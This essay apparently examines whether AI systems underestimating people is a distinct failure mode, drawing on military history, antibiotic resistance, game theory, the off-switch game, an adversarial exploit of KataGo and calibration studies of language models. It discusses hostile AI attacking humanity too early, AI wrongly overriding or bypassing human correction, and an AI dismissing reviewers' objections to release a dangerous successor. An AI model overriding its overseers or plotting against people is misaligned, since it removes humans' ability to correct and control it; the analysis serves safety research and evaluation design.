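People were the more capable side, but their plan was far too optimistic. Even at one bullet per bird, the soldiers had only enough ammunition for half the emus. At the ten bullets per bird that Meredith reported, they would have needed 200,000 bullets. The planners underestimated how well emus could survive gunfire, but the emus did not outwit anyone, and the government could have sent more guns if it had cared enough. It later paid hunters a bounty, and they killed tens of thousands of birds.

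Antibiotic resistance is a more serious example, and it differs in that the bacteria do nothing clever. Suppose an infection contains ten billion bacteria, and one in every 100 million happens to have a mutation that protects it against a drug. About 100 bacteria will survive the drug and multiply. A doctor who knew everything about how a typical bacterium responds to the drug could still be surprised by the result.

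To avoid the surprise, the doctor needs to know how many bacteria there are, how much they vary and how fast the survivors multiply. One solution is to give two drugs at once. If one bacterium in 100 million resists each drug and the mutations are independent, only one in ten million billion resists both. An infection of this size would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a bacterium. The doctor can calculate this without any beliefs about what bacteria want or how well they reason.

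Being surprised by an evolving population is therefore a different error from misjudging an agent. It is also unclear whether antibiotic resistance surprised experts. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would produce resistant bacteria. Resistance spread anyway, partly because each patient and doctor had a reason to use the drugs and the harm fell mostly on others.

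The comparison with bacteria is still useful for a system that stays the same while many people try to beat it. If thousands of people each try something different, one of them may find a weakness by luck, and the rest can copy it. The trick that beat KataGo spread in much the same way. A system could correctly judge that each person had almost no chance of winning and still lose to the group.

### What chess leaves out

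Chess makes superior intelligence look decisive because it removes most of the other things that decide conflicts. For example, both chess players see the whole board, whereas Chelmsford did not know where 20,000 Zulus were and Albertone did not know which hill he was on. A more intelligent commander might have scouted better, but could not have worked out the enemy's position by reasoning alone.

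Chess players also start with equal forces and have no allies or reinforcements to call on, whereas Cortés won by bringing others over to his side. Handicap games change only the starting forces, but that can be enough for even a moderate player to beat a program that would easily beat them in an equal game.

In chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Most real disputes, unlike chess, have some outcomes that are bad for everyone, as in the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. If only one swerves, she loses a point and the other gains one. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if neither does, they crash and lose ten points each.

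Driving straight on is the best response only if the other driver is more than 90% likely to swerve. Suppose a machine puts the chance at 95% when it is 80%. It drives on, expecting to gain 0.45 points, but on average it loses 1.2. The machine has underestimated the person's resolve, much as the Americans did in Vietnam, and greater driving skill would not help it. The person can even win by being less flexible. If she visibly locks her steering wheel, the machine's best response is to swerve, however intelligent it is.

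People can also use AI themselves. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that we should compare an AI that makes its own long-term plans with people who have AI tools. They imagine two competing companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect most of AI's advantage to lie in work that people can check piece by piece, such as engineering, and the human-led company would have that advantage too.

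Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the claim that extra intelligence helps less with long-term plans. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules never change. Real events depend on many people and accidents, so beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had scored lower on average.

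The Swedish figures are weak evidence, because they cover only the range of human ability, and pay reflects many things besides the quality of someone's plans. The argument about tools is stronger, but it assumes that people's AI tools stay on their side and work as intended. Tools built on the same model as the hostile system might share its goals, or at least its blind spots. But if the tools are reliable, a hostile system that judged people by what they can do unaided would badly underestimate them. This problem doesn't arise for a chess program, because the rules forbid its opponent to use another program.

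### Famous upsets and the size of the gap

People remember upsets better than routine victories. Thompson counts more than three dozen books on the Zulu War since 1965, seven of them about Isandlwana alone. Far fewer people have heard of Coatit. The same bias affects how people remember the conquistadors. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have reached Mexico alive. His expedition rarely appears in arguments about how a small force can conquer a large one.

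This bias can make contempt look more dangerous than it is. Suppose stronger armies fight 100 campaigns, 80 under commanders who despise the enemy and 20 under commanders who respect it. If a fifth of each group loses, contemptuous commanders will lead 16 of the 20 losing campaigns. A historian who studied only the defeats would find contempt in 80% of them, even though it made no difference to the results. To find out whether contempt matters, historians would also have to record what the winners believed. Arreguín-Toft's data include the strong sides' victories but not what those sides expected beforehand.

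The size of the gap between the two sides also matters. In the earlier example, a win gains one point and a defeat loses ten, so fighting is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 91%. A system that overrates its chances by ten percentage points will make the wrong choice only if its true chance is between 81% and 91%. At 50%, it will still decline to fight, and at 99%, it will be right to fight anyway. Modest underestimation is therefore most dangerous to a system that is much stronger than its opponent but not overwhelmingly so. A low opinion of the opponent can also reduce the chance of winning, as it did when Chelmsford left his camp unfortified, but this effect also matters less as the gap grows.

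People worry most about AI that is far more intelligent than they are, and none of these analogies shows what happens across such a gap when the weaker side can study its opponent and make a plan, as people could. The British and the Zulus differed in weapons and organisation, but both had human commanders. People are far more intelligent than emus or bacteria, but emus and bacteria can't study an opponent or plan. The nearest thing to a precedent is still the amateur who learned how to beat KataGo.

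## Is this a failure mode of its own?

A failure mode is a recognisable way for a system to go wrong. Underestimating people deserves its own entry on a list of AI failure modes only if the entry would help someone find or fix a problem that the other entries miss. To do that, it would need its own cause, a sign that distinguishes it from similar errors, or a remedy that nobody would otherwise try.

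The causes of underestimation are not very distinctive. Scarce feedback and a narrow set of training opponents can make a system either underrate or overrate people. Assuming that nobody else thinks as deeply as oneself leads only to underrating, but the evidence for this assumption comes from human players, and nobody has shown that AI systems make it too.

One sign of a distinct failure mode would be overconfidence that appears only when people oppose the system. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks alone and 100 similar tasks while people try to stop it, and estimates an 80% chance of success on each. It succeeds at 80 of the solo tasks but only 50 of the others. A generally overconfident system would have fallen short of its estimate on both sets, so this system's error has something to do with the people.

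The sign of the error also points to a remedy, which is to give the system better information about what people can do. Lowering all its forecasts by 15 points would make it 15 points too pessimistic about working alone and still leave it 15 points too optimistic about beating people.

### Is it just poor calibration?

Underestimating its opponents and overestimating itself both harm a system by making it too sure of winning. If its estimates of its chances matched its results, it would stay out of contests it was likely to lose, whatever it thought of people. On this view, researchers should work on calibration in general and don't need a separate category for underestimating others.

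But good calibration overall can hide an error about one group. Suppose a system plays half its matches against programs and half against people, and gives itself an 80% chance in all of them. It wins 95% of the matches against programs and 65% of those against people. It wins 80% overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated, even though it overestimates its chances against people by 15 percentage points. A tester could catch this by checking calibration separately for each kind of opponent. The tester would then be measuring beliefs about people separately, which is most of what a separate category would achieve.

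Mishandling a correction is harder to classify as a calibration failure. In the off-switch game, a robot can know the true odds that its action is harmful and still wrongly bypass a person, because it has the wrong idea of her judgement. That could be called poor calibration about her, but if the term covers every mistaken probability, it covers most of the mistakes a system can make and no longer helps anyone find the cause.

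### Is it just a lack of robustness?

A robust system works reliably in unfamiliar conditions. A lack of robustness explains defeats like KataGo's losses to the ring trick better than underestimation does, because KataGo misjudged the position on the board and its estimate of its opponent hardly mattered.

However, we can't use this explanation to predict how often a weakness will matter. Dangerous rings are rare in ordinary play, so nobody could have predicted from KataGo's record that a player who knew the trick could make one in nearly every game. To predict how much a weakness will matter, we have to judge whether people can find it, learn to use it and teach it to others. Any complex system will have some weaknesses, and a system that underestimates people will act as though nobody will find them.

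An override also doesn't require an unusual input. An order to stop is routine, and a robot can process it exactly as its designers intended and still disobey it because it models people as choosing almost at random.

### Is it harmless without bad goals?

When a well-meaning program underestimates its opponent and loses a game, the loss is the only harm. A system would start a war with humanity only if its aims conflicted with ours, and underestimating people might then protect them by leading it to attack too early. A well-meaning system also has a reason to correct its false beliefs, because they interfere with its aims, while a system with bad goals has no reason to want better ones. This suggests that safety researchers should concentrate on goals.

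The off-switch game is the best argument that underestimating people is a failure mode of its own, because its robot wants only what is good for the person and may still overrule her when she is right if it underestimates her judgement. The damage depends on what people have entrusted to the system. For example, if a company asks a well-meaning AI to check whether a more powerful successor is safe, and the AI thinks too little of the human reviewers' judgement, it may dismiss a sound objection from them and recommend releasing a dangerous system.

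Good intentions may not correct the error either, because a robot that bypasses someone doesn't learn whether she would have stopped it.

This error can cause three harms: lost games, premature attacks and wrongful overrides. Poor robustness explains much of what happens in lost games, and a premature attack requires hostile goals. A wrongful override is therefore the strongest candidate for a separate category.

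### Where published lists would put it

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists five ways interactions among several agents can go wrong. Agents can jointly push a system past a limit that none of them would reach alone. They can clash despite having compatible goals. One agent can exploit gaps in another's model of the world, feed it false or selected evidence, or tamper with its goals. Manheim traces all five to models that don't fully account for other agents, and notes that many systems ignore their opponents or treat them as random noise.

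Exploiting gaps is the closest match. In one of Manheim's simplified models, a victim chooses by an imperfect measurement, and an opponent steers the victim towards cases where the measurement is least reliable. Suppose a buyer picks used cars by an inspection score. The cars' true quality and the score's errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points, so a car that scores 20 points above average is really about 10 points above. If a dealer stocks only cars that are hard to inspect, so that the errors are three times as large, a car with the same score is really only about 2 points above average. The buyer overpays because she didn't allow for the dealer choosing which cars she would see.

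This also describes the KataGo adversary, which was the weaker player but had the better model of its opponent. It does not describe overrides well, since Manheim is concerned with agents that do badly because of other agents' actions, and an override does harm by stopping a person from acting.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 types. None of the 24 descriptions mentions an AI's estimate of what people can do, though one type covers people who trust AI too much. This doesn't show that experts considered the idea and rejected it, because the average framework covered just eight of the 24 types and only 7% of the frameworks included any risks from interactions among several agents.

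Critch and Krueger come closest to naming the problem. One of their research directions, on predicting what reasoners with limited abilities can do, includes getting AI systems to account for human limitations. They explain that this matters because what we conclude about people's wishes depends on what we think of their abilities. For example, when a student fails an exam, we assume she wasn't able to pass if her memory is poor, but we may suspect she didn't care if her memory is excellent.

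A system that underrates people could therefore also misread what they want. If someone deliberately leaves a task undone, the system may decide that she couldn't manage it and do it for her.

The table shows where each of the three harms would probably go in these lists, although none of them describes the harms in these terms.

| Harm | Manheim | Slattery and colleagues | Critch and Krueger |
|---|---|---|---|
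| The system loses a contest | Exploited gaps in a model | Lack of robustness, or multi-agent risks | Predicting limited reasoners |
| The system wrongly overrides a person | No clear place | Loss of human agency | Calibrated confidence |
| A hostile system attacks too early | Exploited gaps in a model | AI pursuing its own goals | No clear place |

Critch and Krueger classify overrides as a calibration problem because they treat Carey's faulty robot as miscalibrated about when to defer. They also compare two rules for deferring. Under the first, the system defers when the person is more likely than it is to be right. Under the second, it defers when she would think that it should have deferred. The rules differ when she is mistaken but still wants to keep control. The second offers some protection against underestimation, because the system can follow it even with a low opinion of her judgement,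 as long as it knows what she would want.

### Would a more capable system correct itself?

If the error disappears as systems improve, a separate category would be useful only for a while. People who write about AI risk disagree about whether it will, though they mostly argue about overconfidence in general.

Sceptics say that a dangerous AI would not stay overconfident. To threaten the world, it would have to carry out long projects, set priorities and learn from its failures. After a few failures, it would notice that its forecasts were too high, and it could easily correct them by lowering them all. An AI that didn't do this would keep wasting effort on plans that would fail.

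A recent experiment in mathematics shows how well such a simple correction can work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing problems that were unclear or already solved left 87. The model's average estimate was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

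Its estimates were still informative. If we compare a random problem that it solved with a random one that it didn't, it had given the solved one the higher chance about 71% of the time. Subtracting 51 points from every estimate, the average size of the error, brings most of them close to the results:

| Problems | Average estimate | Estimate minus 51 points | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 53% | 2% | 5% |
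| 19 | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| 17 | 72% | 21% | 18% |
| 8 | 83% | 32% | 38% |

(The remaining problem, which the model rated at 90%, went unsolved.) This test favors the correction, because the 51 points come from the same problems. The original error may also be unusually large, because the model kept only problems it thought it could solve, which would have overrepresented the ones it had overrated.

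The other side points out that a correction like this has to be learned. We know to subtract 51 points only because the model tried all 87 problems, and the same correction would be far too large for easy problems. For each kind of question, a system has to collect cases with known answers, work out how its estimates go wrong and build a correction. It might not do this where the data are hard to get, where it can't tell which cases it gets wrong, or where the question didn't seem important until circumstances changed. All three conditions could apply to the question of how well people would respond to an AI attack.

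This side also points out that the most successful people are often not the best calibrated, which suggests that other skills can matter more than calibration. The sceptics answer that this may be a selection effect. If many people take long shots, those who succeed will include many who were overconfident and lucky.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The sceptics doubt that a capable AI would be overconfident about everything, but accept that it might predict badly where it has little data. A hostile AI has little data about how people would fight back, because it can't rehearse an attack on them without revealing itself. An assistant that people correct thousands of times a day is much better placed to learn when those people are right, provided someone records how the corrections turned out.

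The most capable systems might correct their own overconfidence, but only after earlier ones had done serious damage, for example by building successors that they wrongly believed were safe. One participant in the debate guessed that there was a 30% chance that the first AIs capable of this kind of damage would be much worse than humans at learning from mistakes. Developers may not fix the problem, even if the fix is easy, because a well-calibrated AI might tell a company that it could not safely continue, and the company might not want to hear that.

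### What the measurements show

So far, measurements of language models don't show a steady relationship between capability and calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration. But newer models were not always better, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared a frontier model with a 32-billion-parameter model on the same questions. The frontier model succeeded more often (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was twice as large.

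The results also depend on the model family and the kind of task. On short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones, but found no such trend among GPT or Llama models. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In *Blind Spots*, two nine-billion-parameter models were too optimistic by 22 and 38 points, so size alone doesn't determine the error.

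These studies measured what models believe about themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested their beliefs about other people. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short answers to a question about happiness, and six models had to match each answer to its writer. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but its average confidence was 67%. The much older GPT-4o had a confidence of 86% but was right 25% of the time, which is worse than the one-third expected from guessing.

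This is only weak support for the idea that capable systems judge people better. Lee used only three texts, chosen because the youngest writer sounded the most formal. DeepSeek V4, one of the newer models, did slightly worse than GPT-4o. When the models had to estimate the youngest writer's age without a list of options, even Claude Fable 5 came close only 26% of the time.

Training can make calibration worse while making a model more capable. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained a small model on mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its average confidence rose from 88% to over 98%, and it became too sure of its wrong answers. Existing methods for fixing the calibration made the model less accurate.

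*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found a way to avoid this trade-off by also rewarding honest probabilities. One way is to subtract the square of the gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 70% of the time then loses 0.30 points on average if it always claims certainty, but only 0.21 if it says 70%. Training with rewards of this general kind improved calibration and kept accuracy high.

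*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a similar success with small models in text-based environments. The models learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, and they succeeded as often as before. So good calibration need not reduce performance much, but models don't reliably acquire it just by getting better at their work. To extend the method to beliefs about people, developers would also need records of how people had performed.

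### Harder problems and the same mistakes

Another argument is that greater capability only moves a system's mistakes to harder problems. Agents learn difficult skills by trying and failing, and an ambitious agent will always be attempting something slightly beyond what it has mastered. A more capable system's mistakes might also do more damage, because it would be attempting bigger things. The mathematics experiment is consistent with this, since the model could settle open conjectures but greatly overestimated how many.

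Critics reply that a system can learn by reading about people's failures and by practising in simulations. They also doubt that a system's mistakes on very hard problems would help a weaker opponent. For example, Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, but the error gave chimpanzees no advantage over humans.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that a system will keep underestimating people. Beating people without AI tools might be hard for today's systems but easy for later ones, whose mistakes would then be about something else. The error could last longer if people's AI tools kept improving, because the system would then face opponents closer to its level whose abilities kept changing.

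### Which tests would the category add?

Treating this as a separate failure mode would mainly change what researchers measure. In most calibration tests, a model predicts its own performance. The new tests would have the model predict how well people will do, and researchers would compare those predictions with what happened.

Li and colleagues have already done this for exams. Their data included 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each tried by more than 300 students. But they mainly measured whether a model ranked the questions correctly by difficulty. A model whose predicted student scores were 30 points too low on every question would still rank them perfectly. To detect underestimation, researchers have to ask the model for a number, such as the share of students who will answer correctly.

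An evaluation should also use several prompts. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 rate difficulty with no role and while playing weak, average and strong students. Averaging these ratings raised their average correlation with the real difficulty from 0.34 to 0.47. Some of a model's apparent ignorance about people may therefore come from the wording of the question.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 rate how difficult each task would be for a typical language model and, separately, for a typical college graduate. It used these ratings to check other measures, but researchers could adapt the two questions to separate overrating AI from underrating people. Suppose a model predicts that AI will succeed at 90% of some tasks and people at 40%, but the true figures are 70% and 60%. AI's predicted lead is 50 points, and its real lead is 10. Half of the 40-point error comes from overrating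 AI and half from underrating people.

Exams don't cover the abilities that matter most for safety. Researchers could hide 100 faults in a piece of software, ask a model how many a team of human reviewers will find, and compare its estimate with the number they do find. They should count rare, serious faults separately, because people who miss many small faults may still catch the serious ones. They could run similar tests with security teams and staged break-ins. Some of the people should be experts with AI tools and time to prepare, since a system can judge ordinary people accurately and still lose to such experts.

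A system might also hide its real opinion of people. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) suggests a way to check, by training a simple formula to estimate a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. In the best case, these estimates correlated at 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics. This is much higher than Li and colleagues got by asking models directly, although the problems were different. Models may therefore contain information about people that their answers don't reveal. The method again only ranks problems by difficulty, so researchers would have to adapt it to test whether a model expects too little of people.

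These tests carry a risk, because a hostile system that learned to predict people accurately would be harder to stop. Barkan and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that can predict which steps of a cyberattack it will fail at is more useful to an attacker, since failed steps can lead to detection. Developers could reduce the risk by using the test results to decide how far to trust a system and keeping them out of its training data.
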